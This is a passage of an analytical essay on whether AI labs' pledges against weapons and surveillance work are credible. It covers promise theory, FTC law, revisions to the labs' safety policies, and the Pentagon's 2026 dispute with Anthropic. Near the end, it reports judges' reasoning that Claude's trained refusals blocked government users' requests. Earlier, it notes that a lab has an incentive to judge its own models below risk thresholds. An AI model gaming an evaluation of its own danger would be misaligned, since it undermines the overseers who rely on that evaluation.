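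On Scanlon's account, a promise binds only when it actually assures somebody, so a lab that nobody believes also cannot make a binding promise. It would be odd if a lab could avoid being bound by new promises by breaking enough earlier ones. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, objects that the theory wrongly implies that some people cannot make binding promises, and proposes a modified version.

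The premise that inviting reliance creates an obligation is harder to apply when a lab reserves the right to change its principles. Labs can normally amend their usage policies, and Google's 2018 post announced "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". Such a reservation resembles the marcher's remark that he isn't promising, and if it is clear enough, nobody has grounds to expect permanence. Google's wording was less clear, because adapting an approach could mean finding better ways to stay out of weapons work, and Google stated flatly on the same page what it would not do. The fairest reading is probably that Google would keep to the list until it announced otherwise. That is weaker than a permanent promise, but it still obliges the company to follow the list while it stands and to warn people before dropping it.

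Warning people that a principle may change does not protect everyone who relies on it. A researcher might have joined DeepMind in 2019 because of the weapons pledge and spent six years improving its models. When Google dropped the pledge, she could have resigned, but she could not have taken her work out of the models that the company went on to offer the Pentagon. She could reasonably complain that Google changed the terms on work she had already done. It's not obvious how Google could remedy this, since nobody can separate her contribution from everyone else's.

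Changed circumstances can excuse a broken promise, and Principle F allows for special justification. If an enemy were about to overrun a country, a lab there could reasonably set aside a pledge never to help the country's army. The reasons Google gave in 2025 were weaker. In Google's *Responsible AI*, Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, nearly as pervasive as mobile phones, and that companies were competing for leadership in a more complex geopolitical landscape. The spread of AI makes it harder for Google to know what customers do with it, but no harder to refuse to design a weapon. The 2018 post had also already discussed general-purpose tools and technologies with several uses.

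Competition gives Google a better reason to regret the pledge than to break it. Fortune (2026) lists OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that have agreed to Pentagon terms similar to Google's, so Google might lose a contract by refusing without preventing any harm. But if that excused breaking the pledge, a promise to turn down profitable work would lapse as soon as the work became profitable. On Raz's account, a promisor should disregard certain considerations, and commercial cost is surely one of them. Google's refusal would also still matter to the imagined researcher if a competitor built the weapon, because she asked only that her own work not go into one.

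The argument is strongest for employees. It gives them a right to have the lab follow the principle while it is in force and warn them clearly before dropping it, but not a right to a permanent ban.

### Two reversals

A lab breaches a principle if it acts against it while it is still in force. It revises the principle openly if it says in advance what it is dropping and why. The changes OpenAI made in January 2024 and Google made in February 2025 fall between a breach and an open revision. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported the first change, and SiliconANGLE (2025) set out Google's replacement wording.

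| | OpenAI, 10 January 2024 | Google, 4 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Old wording | No activity with a "high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare" | "We will not design or deploy" AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" |
| New wording | Do not "use our service to harm yourself or others"; "develop or use weapons" is an example | "Appropriate human oversight", in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |
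| Reasons offered | A clearer and more readable policy; room for some national security work | AI is now a general-purpose technology; shared standards exist; democracies should lead in a global competition |
| Notice | No announcement; The Intercept reported the change two days later | A post announcing "updates" without mentioning the dropped pledges, and a one-line note above the 2018 text |

OpenAI's ban was a rule for users of its service. The company had not explicitly said that it would turn armies away, and in 2023 it would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban against the Pentagon. Anyone who knew this could hardly claim to have felt assured. But most readers would not have known, and would have taken "military and warfare" to mean that soldiers could not use ChatGPT for their work.

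OpenAI explained that it was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Verdict quotes a spokesperson as saying that "it was not clear" whether the old policy allowed such projects. If the work began before the policy changed on 10 January, it went against the old policy's plain wording. Securing open-source software is among the least harmful kinds of work for the Pentagon, and OpenAI could have written an exception for it, but it removed the whole category instead. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that the switch from "military and warfare" to "weapons" left room to support military operations short of developing weapons.

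A contract document dated 27 February 2026 lets OpenAI send engineers to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. OpenAI's 2023 ban, which it later deleted, would probably not have allowed this. OpenAI responds that its current red lines are in the signed agreement as well as on its website. That makes them a different sort of commitment from the ban, which was in a usage policy that OpenAI could rewrite without another party's agreement.

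Google's old text was closer to a promise because it covered Google's own conduct and made a commitment to employees who had just protested. It never ruled out military customers, and in the 2018 post Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The DeepMind staff who wrote in 2024 believed Google's cloud contract with Israel violated the principles. Google replied that the contract was not directed at military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence. The evidence does not establish a clear breach before February 2025.

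Google gave poor notice that it had dropped the two pledges. Fortune (2025) reported that a Google spokesperson, when asked about them, pointed to the blog post, which does not mention them. According to Turner, who was a research scientist at Google DeepMind at the time, Hassabis later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Journalists spotted the deletion at once, so hardly anyone who followed the news was deceived for long. But DeepMind's staff had heard Ibrahim rule out weapons and mass surveillance only eight months earlier, and they deserved to hear from the company that this no longer held. An open revision would have named the two pledges, given a date, and left people time to object or resign before Google signed anything.

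DeepMind may turn out to have broken a different commitment. In 2018 the company, Hassabis and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Google's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon reportedly gives it no veto over how the department uses its models. Turner, who campaigned against the deal and resigned over it, thinks a signatory has three honest options: explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, explain why they no longer hold it, or quit. Turner is not a neutral source, and it is not publicly known whether the Pentagon has put Google's models into such weapons. But Google's 2025 edit to its principles did not withdraw this separate pledge, and "support" could cover supplying a model without restrictions.

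### What the law adds

A moral obligation to staff does not give anyone a case in court. The most relevant American law is consumer protection law, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces nationally. The agency told the Senate that its job is to stop businesses from treating people unfairly or deceiving them (FTC, 2026). Since 1983 it has treated a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A lab that advertised a ban on surveillance work while secretly selling surveillance tools would be at risk, but one that sincerely announced a ban and dropped it two years later would mostly be safe, because its statement was accurate when made.

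The FTC has been stricter when customers had already given a company something. In 2004 it brought and settled a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading courses. The company had told customers it would not share their personal information, then rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new terms to information it had collected under the old ones. The imagined DeepMind researcher has a similar grievance, but she was an employee, so consumer law does not obviously help her.

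The FTC is now investigating AI companies. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the inquiry on 30 September, a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House. Two weeks later, the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. It wants documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The agency could use these to compare what the companies told the public with what they did. It has since demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

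Nothing in these reports suggests that the FTC is asking about pledges on surveillance or weapons. The state lawsuits against OpenAI are also about harm to users. In October 2026 eight states sued the company under consumer protection laws, accusing it of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes Iowa's attorney general as saying that OpenAI calls the product safe while it gives dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it had built industry-leading protections. A parent who relied on such a claim is a consumer in the ordinary sense, but someone an agency watches using a model usually isn't the lab's customer and may never find out about the surveillance.

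The FTC is also an odd agency to enforce a lab's promise to refuse the government. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which responds to AI incidents. The agency seems unlikely to sue a lab for helping another part of the administration monitor Americans. State attorneys general are more independent, and shareholders can sue a listed company over false statements that affected its share price.

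Such plaintiffs often lose if the statement was vague. American courts distinguish factual claims from "puffery", meaning general boasts and aspirations that a reasonable person would not rely on. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had resigned after violating the company's publicised ethics code. The judges considered such a code inherently aspirational, and thought a company could not be liable for adopting one whenever somebody broke it. This makes some sense, because a court cannot easily test whether a company was "responsible", and firms that risked a lawsuit over every lapse might stop publishing ethics codes.

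The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company argued that its advertisement was a mere puff, and lost partly because the advertisement said the company had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show its sincerity. Courts would probably find "we will not design or deploy", from Google's 2018 AI principles, harder to dismiss as aspiration than "Bold Innovation", one of the three tenets Google adopted in 2025. A lab's lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer the vaguer wording, even when the lab intends to behave well.

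## What makes a promise credible

A lab that would never help with mass surveillance can publish the same pledge against it as a lab that would help for enough money, so anyone relying on the pledge needs other evidence. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1950s, usually with governments, trade unions and house buyers as examples. They have concluded that even a sincere promise can be unreliable.

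### Why sincerity is not enough

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and is not bound by it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender with private information and a receiver who acts on the sender's report. If their interests differ somewhat, the receiver cannot believe an exact report, because the sender has a reason to distort it. In equilibrium, the sender instead reveals only the range in which the truth falls. Such reports can convey more when the two parties' preferences are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected some steps in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem stands.

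A simple version of the model can be applied to an AI lab, using invented numbers. Suppose a lab's real restraint lies somewhere between 0 (it will sell anything to anyone) and 1 (no price would move it), with every value equally likely. The public wants to rate the lab accurately, but the lab wants a rating 0.1 above its true value. The public can then believe at most two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and will rate the lab at the middle of whichever range the lab reports, 0.15 or 0.65. A lab at exactly 0.3 would like a rating of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Every other lab does better by reporting its true range.

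The message that claims more restraint covers the wider range of actual levels of restraint, so the public learns less from it. If the lab wanted the public to overrate its restraint by 0.25 or more, the public could learn nothing from its statements. A lab that competes for idealistic engineers has a lot to gain from looking principled, so its unsupported statements are less credible.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, identified a problem that would remain even if everyone knew the lab's true intentions. In their example, a government that does not want people to build houses on a flood plain could announce that it will never pay for dams there. But once the houses exist, dams are worth their cost, and the government will build them. People can foresee this, so they build the houses. Patents raise the same problem. A government that wants inventions should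 promise inventors a monopoly, but once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it.

The problem in these examples comes from the order of events, not from a greedy or dishonest government. People anticipate later policy and adjust what they do earlier, and the best plan takes that effect into account. By the later date, people have already acted, so a government that simply does what is best from then on ignores that effect. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, remarks that it is easy to see why citizens complain about a despot, and that Kydland and Prescott's result was surprising because it holds even in a society of identical households.

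A lab that attracts researchers by promising never to do surveillance work will keep the models they train even if it later breaks the promise. By then its managers may believe that a surveillance contract would pay for safety research, or would otherwise go to a less careful competitor. A recruit who could foresee this would discount the promise from the start, even though the managers meant it. Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should follow rules instead of deciding case by case. A rule helps a lab make a credible promise only if the lab cannot repeal it when it becomes inconvenient, and labs can normally repeal their usage policies.

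### Giving up one's own options

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, looked for ways to make such a rule binding. He imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him if he merely says so. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, his claim becomes true. Because the house is worth $20,000 to him, he would gain at most $4,000 by paying more than $16,000, and he would forfeit $5,000.

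Schelling points out that the seller can pay the third party to call off the bet. A lab that owed its own shareholders a penalty for taking surveillance work would have the same problem, since the shareholders might gladly waive the penalty. A commitment is stronger if whoever can release the lab from it would lose by doing so.

Schelling also discusses the "right" to be sued, which textbooks list among the privileges of corporations. This right is valuable because a company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract. When an agency uses a lab's model to watch people, those people can rarely sue the lab for breaking its pledge, so the pledge lacks this source of credibility.

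A company can pledge its reputation instead. Schelling argues that this works only if other people know both what the company promised and what it did. Vagueness also weakens a pledge. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to European countries with sound policies and less to the others. The plan seemed implausible because the agency had not yet fixed the basic amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. Google's promise of "appropriate human oversight" is similarly hard to check, because outsiders don't know what level of oversight would count as inappropriate.

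Sometimes it helps to be unable to do what others demand. A secret ballot prevents a voter from proving how he voted, which makes it harder to sell his vote but also protects him from threats. At Yale, where Schelling taught, instructors could not change a grade once the university had recorded it, so there was little point in pressing them. A lab with no technical means of removing its model's refusals would be similarly protected from pressure to remove them. But Schelling warns that if both sides bind themselves to incompatible positions, neither can retreat, and both may suffer the damage that each hoped the other would back down to avoid.

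In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) describes two ways leaders can make their word believable. They can sink costs in advance, for example by mobilising troops, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they back down, for example by making a public threat that voters will punish them for abandoning. Anthropic sank a cost when it gave up its revenue from firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and it tied its hands, at least somewhat, when it publicly named its red lines.

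Money a lab has already spent gives it no new reason to keep its promise, because the money is gone either way. But the spending can be evidence of whether the lab is sincere. Suppose, again with invented figures, that public trust is worth $500 million over the years to a lab that will keep its promise, but only $200 million to one that will break it and soon lose that trust. A visible sacrifice of $300 million to gain that trust would be worthwhile only for the first lab, so an outsider who sees it can infer that the lab intends to keep its promise. A sacrifice of $100 million would be worthwhile for both, so it wouldn't distinguish them. Tying a lab's hands, by contrast, changes what the lab will want to do when it is later tempted to break its promise.

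In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely. Quek tested both methods and two others experimentally in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* and found that each can improve credibility when the costs are high. A company may not be able to predict how customers and staff will react to a broken promise as well as the leaders in Fearon's model can predict how their voters will react.

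### When keeping a promise pays

A simple condition brings these ideas together. A company that cares only about money will keep its promise when

p × L ≥ G + C

Here p is the chance that somebody discovers a breach, and L is the resulting harm to the company, such as losing staff, customers or a lawsuit. G is what the company gains by breaking the promise, usually the profit on a contract. C is the penalty the other party imposes if the company keeps its promise, which is zero if a disappointed customer simply buys elsewhere.

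The figures below are invented and in billions of dollars. The gain of 0.2 matches the $200 million ceiling on the Pentagon's 2025 awards, though a contract's profit would be smaller than its revenue.

| Case | p | L | G | C | p × L | G + C | Does the company keep its promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary customer offers a contract | 0.1 | 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Yes |
| The customer also threatens a penalty | 0.1 | 3 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.3 | 2.2 | No |
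| The customer threatens a penalty, but a breach would be hard to hide | 0.8 | 3 | 0.2 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.2 | Yes |

The contract is the same size in all three cases, and it would have to be ten times as large to put as much pressure on the company as the penalty does. The company keeps its word if the chance of discovery is at least 7 per cent without the penalty, or 73 per cent with it. Secrecy alone can also undo the promise. If the chance of discovery in the ordinary case fell from 10 to 5 per cent, the expected loss would be 0.15 against a gain of 0.2, and the company would break its word even though nobody had threatened it. The value of a lab's defence contracts may therefore be the wrong measure of its independence.

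The penalty can be unrelated to the contract. Schelling observes that an extortionate threat becomes more useful when a negotiator can attach it to ordinary business. When two countries negotiate tariffs on cheese and cars, one can threaten to raise a third tariff purely as a punishment, provided the other's representatives have authority to discuss it. A government that buys AI models also regulates, investigates and licenses the companies that make them, so it can make many such threats. It can also classify the work, which lowers the chance of discovery. With a 2 per cent chance of discovery, the company in the table would keep its promise only if exposure would cost it $110 billion.

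The loss from exposure is the hardest figure to guess. Three billion dollars is small for a company like Anthropic, whose shares were worth more than $2 trillion when they began trading. A 1 per cent fall in its share price would reduce its market value by $20 billion. But investors might not sell on the news that a lab had broken a promise in order to win government business, and some might buy.

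The condition also doesn't describe every executive, since some would refuse to help with repression even at a large loss. Staff who joined because of a promise may resign if the company breaks it, which adds to L, and they may tell a journalist, which adds to p. A lab whose engineers could easily find other jobs therefore has more reason to keep its word than the contract's value would suggest.

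Labs and governments deal with each other for years. Schelling notes that many agreements hold only because each side values future agreements more than what it could gain by cheating now. A lab that gives in once may teach its customer that threats work, and face a larger demand next time. But repeated dealings can also weaken the promise, because a government that expects to need many more concessions has a reason to punish the first refusal severely.

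The condition also assumes that the promise stays in force, but a company that can amend its own policy may prefer to withdraw the promise openly. Suppose that would cost it $500 million in lost trust. In the first case in the table, the company would still keep its promise, because the contract is worth only $200 million. In the third case, secretly breaking the promise would be too risky, but the company would withdraw it, because announcing a new policy would let it escape $2.2 billion of pressure for $500 million. Close monitoring therefore protects a promise much better if the company has also given up the power to rewrite it.

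### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple joined in July 2024, but xAI has not signed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) examines what all 16 had done to keep their commitments.

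The commitments were often too vague to check directly. One said that companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". So the researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. A company earned a point if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

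The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 per cent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 76.7. Apple came last with 13.3. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy of the model. They averaged 17 per cent on this, and 11 scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its word, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Describing defences in detail might also help attackers get past them. Only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme for catching disloyal insiders, but others may have had one without disclosing it.

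Some scores are probably too generous. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92 per cent, partly because companies that made no such models received full marks. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

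A high score is also weak evidence of credibility if the company would have done the same thing without promising. All 16 companies published what their models can do, which also serves as advertising. Far fewer did things that brought no obvious commercial benefit, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements that met the researchers' test for sharing information with the government. Wang and colleagues report that MIT Technology Review found a similar pattern in 2024 when it questioned the seven original signatories. The six that answered had made more progress on testing their models than on sharing information.

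The White House set up no system to monitor the commitments, so a company that ignored one was unlikely to be caught. None of the study's 30 indicators measures whether a company would turn down a government customer. The study therefore gives some evidence of how open companies are when a promise is fairly easy to keep, but little evidence of what they do when someone punishes them for keeping it.

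### Safety policies the labs have rewritten

Labs have also set themselves demanding rules in their safety policies, which set out how they will handle catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons. These policies address a different danger from surveillance or repression, but they are still useful evidence of how a lab treats its own rules when following them goes against its interests.

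Anthropic published the earliest such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company said it would introduce stricter safeguards when a model reached certain levels of capability, and committed to pause if it could not do so in time. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that no longer contains the commitment to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic also moved one demanding security standard, which would protect models from theft by hostile states, from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. That change bears fairly directly on authoritarian uses, because a government that stole a model could ignore all of Anthropic's rules for its customers.

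Anthropic explained that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had reached a threshold, that governments had been slow to act on safety, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It also argued that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead. These are respectable reasons, and they closely fit the pattern Kydland and Prescott described. In 2023 Anthropic's models were some way below the levels that might require a pause, and the company hoped its promise would encourage competitors to make similar ones. By 2026 its models were approaching those levels, competitors had adopted their own policies, and a pause would have been expensive.

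A footnote in the second version of the old commitment created a loophole that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Schelling argued that loopholes weaken a commitment when the other side can see them. Many readers evidently did not see this one, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for failing to correct the impression that the pause was binding. They themselves had thought it unlikely that the company would ever pause.

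The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to find that its models had not crossed a threshold, because the company made that judgment and a finding that one had could force a pause. A red line against mass surveillance has the same weakness if the lab decides what counts as "mass".

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every lab's safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund disliked the policy change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think it is better to admit that a promise is unrealistic than to keep it on paper and use the escape clause. This seems right as a judgement of Anthropic's honesty, but it is less reassuring to somebody deciding whether to rely on the company's next promise, because the commitment still disappeared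 when keeping it was likely to require sacrifices.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Several of the smaller changes loosened the policy. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted a few minor lapses, including finishing a set of tests three days late, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard, it narrowed that standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders. Other changes tightened the policy. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

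Anthropic has done fairly well on the softer goals that replaced the old commitments. It calls them public goals rather than "hard commitments" and grades its own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months early. Anthropic had also promised regular risk reports, and it published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August.

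Anthropic paused nine months after dropping its promise to do so. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has stopped general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. Amodei announced the pause in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also proposes legislation. If the pause costs Anthropic sales, it is a sunk cost in Fearon's sense and good evidence that the company takes the risk seriously. But it does not tie the company's hands, because Anthropic can resume general release whenever it likes.

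OpenAI has been rewriting its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, and so far the change does not look like a loosening. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, reports that OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 in response to a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early signs that its own Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20 per cent extra computing. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI could have avoided the expense of those safeguards by finding that the model fell just short of that level.

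The contrary evidence about OpenAI is disputed. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team responsible for the framework in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause in the same month that it refused to give up its red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons. One likely reason is that the company had more to lose by pausing. It could have lost its place among the leading labs, whereas the red lines, by its own account, affected only a narrow set of uses and put at risk a contract worth a few days of its spending on compute. Keeping the red lines became a serious risk only when the Pentagon threatened to punish the company for it.

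## How a government customer can punish a kept promise

On 24 February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to drop its red lines on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. The government then stopped buying from the company, ordered others to stop, and officially labelled it a national security risk. Two federal courts have since ruled on these penalties, one in Anthropic's favour and one in the Pentagon's.

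### From the "any lawful use" demand to the ban

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than ordinary customers get. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, sets out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat those exclusions as a security risk, and its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

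In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on another Pentagon platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. On 9 January 2026, in a memo section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

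Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged polite emails about draft wording from December to early March. But Michael had been alarmed to learn that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the American capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog summary of the appeal ruling. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use.

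At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable". He then demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said that otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which can bar a supplier from defence work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' output for national defence.

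Amodei publicly refused on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He called the two threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. The threats are hard to reconcile as risk assessments, but they were consistent as bargaining because either could get rid of the red lines.

According to the radio station WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in the uses Anthropic was refusing: AI mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the dispute was about who decides how the military uses AI, and no planned operation depended on it. But the reported request to analyse bulk commercial data on Americans suggests that at least the surveillance exclusion had practical consequences.

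President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February he posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Departments such as the Pentagon had six months to phase it out, and he threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours.

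Agencies with no military role complied too. The personnel office blocked Claude immediately, a housing finance regulator announced it was dropping Anthropic's products, and the Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to take Claude off its website.

The Pentagon did the paperwork afterwards. Michael's four-page risk memo is dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei a new contract draft and wrote "I think we are very close here". The same day, The Information published a staff memo in which Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". No agreement followed, though Judge Lin's order does not establish that the leak was the reason.

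On 5 or 6 March (accounts differ), the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Claude from all their systems. Hegseth had told Amodei in February that he had many other vendors, and by 1 May the Pentagon had announced deals with eight other companies for its classified networks.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

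| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco (Judge Lin) | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
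| Early ruling | 26 March: injunction suspends the penalties | 8 April: court leaves the exclusion in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: exclusion lawful, by 2 to 1 |

Lin's injunction also suspended the president's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion it was reviewing. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

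In August Judge Lin found the Pentagon's risk assessment largely unfounded. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it. The government then argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin replied that Congress had written the law for covert sabotage, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by stubbornly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon could have bought from another supplier.

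The appeals court's majority read the law in its case much more broadly. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Anthropic's lack of a remote switch did not matter to the judges, because the company shapes every new version and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

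The concern about trained refusals is reasonable, since a commander cannot test a model on every request that might come up in a war, but it does not match the facts of this dispute well. Lin found that the limits on surveillance and weapons in the Pentagon's version were purely contractual, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. One refusal that the government cited happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial Claude. If trained refusals were the danger, signing the "all lawful uses" term would not have removed it. The government made a similar point to Lin when it said that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said.

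Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In her dissent, she argued that "manipulate" should be read in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so requires deliberate and deceptive subversion. In her view, Congress had not aimed the law at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She added that any company replacing Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

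The courts also disagreed about whether the Pentagon could act before hearing from Anthropic. Lin held that nothing was urgent enough to justify this, and that Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about remote access if officials had asked. The majority in Washington held that the need for speed justified it. The Pentagon had sent its evidence on 19 March, considered Anthropic's reply and rejected it on 3 June, so an earlier hearing would have changed nothing.

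### Punishment for refusing or for speaking

Both courts agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's public arguments about AI safety. They differed most directly on whether the Pentagon punished the company for those arguments.

Katsas relied on the order of events, in a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had argued for restrictions since its founding, but the Pentagon still awarded it a contract in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons in democracies. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic finally refused the clause. Henderson had already found that the law did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not decide this point.

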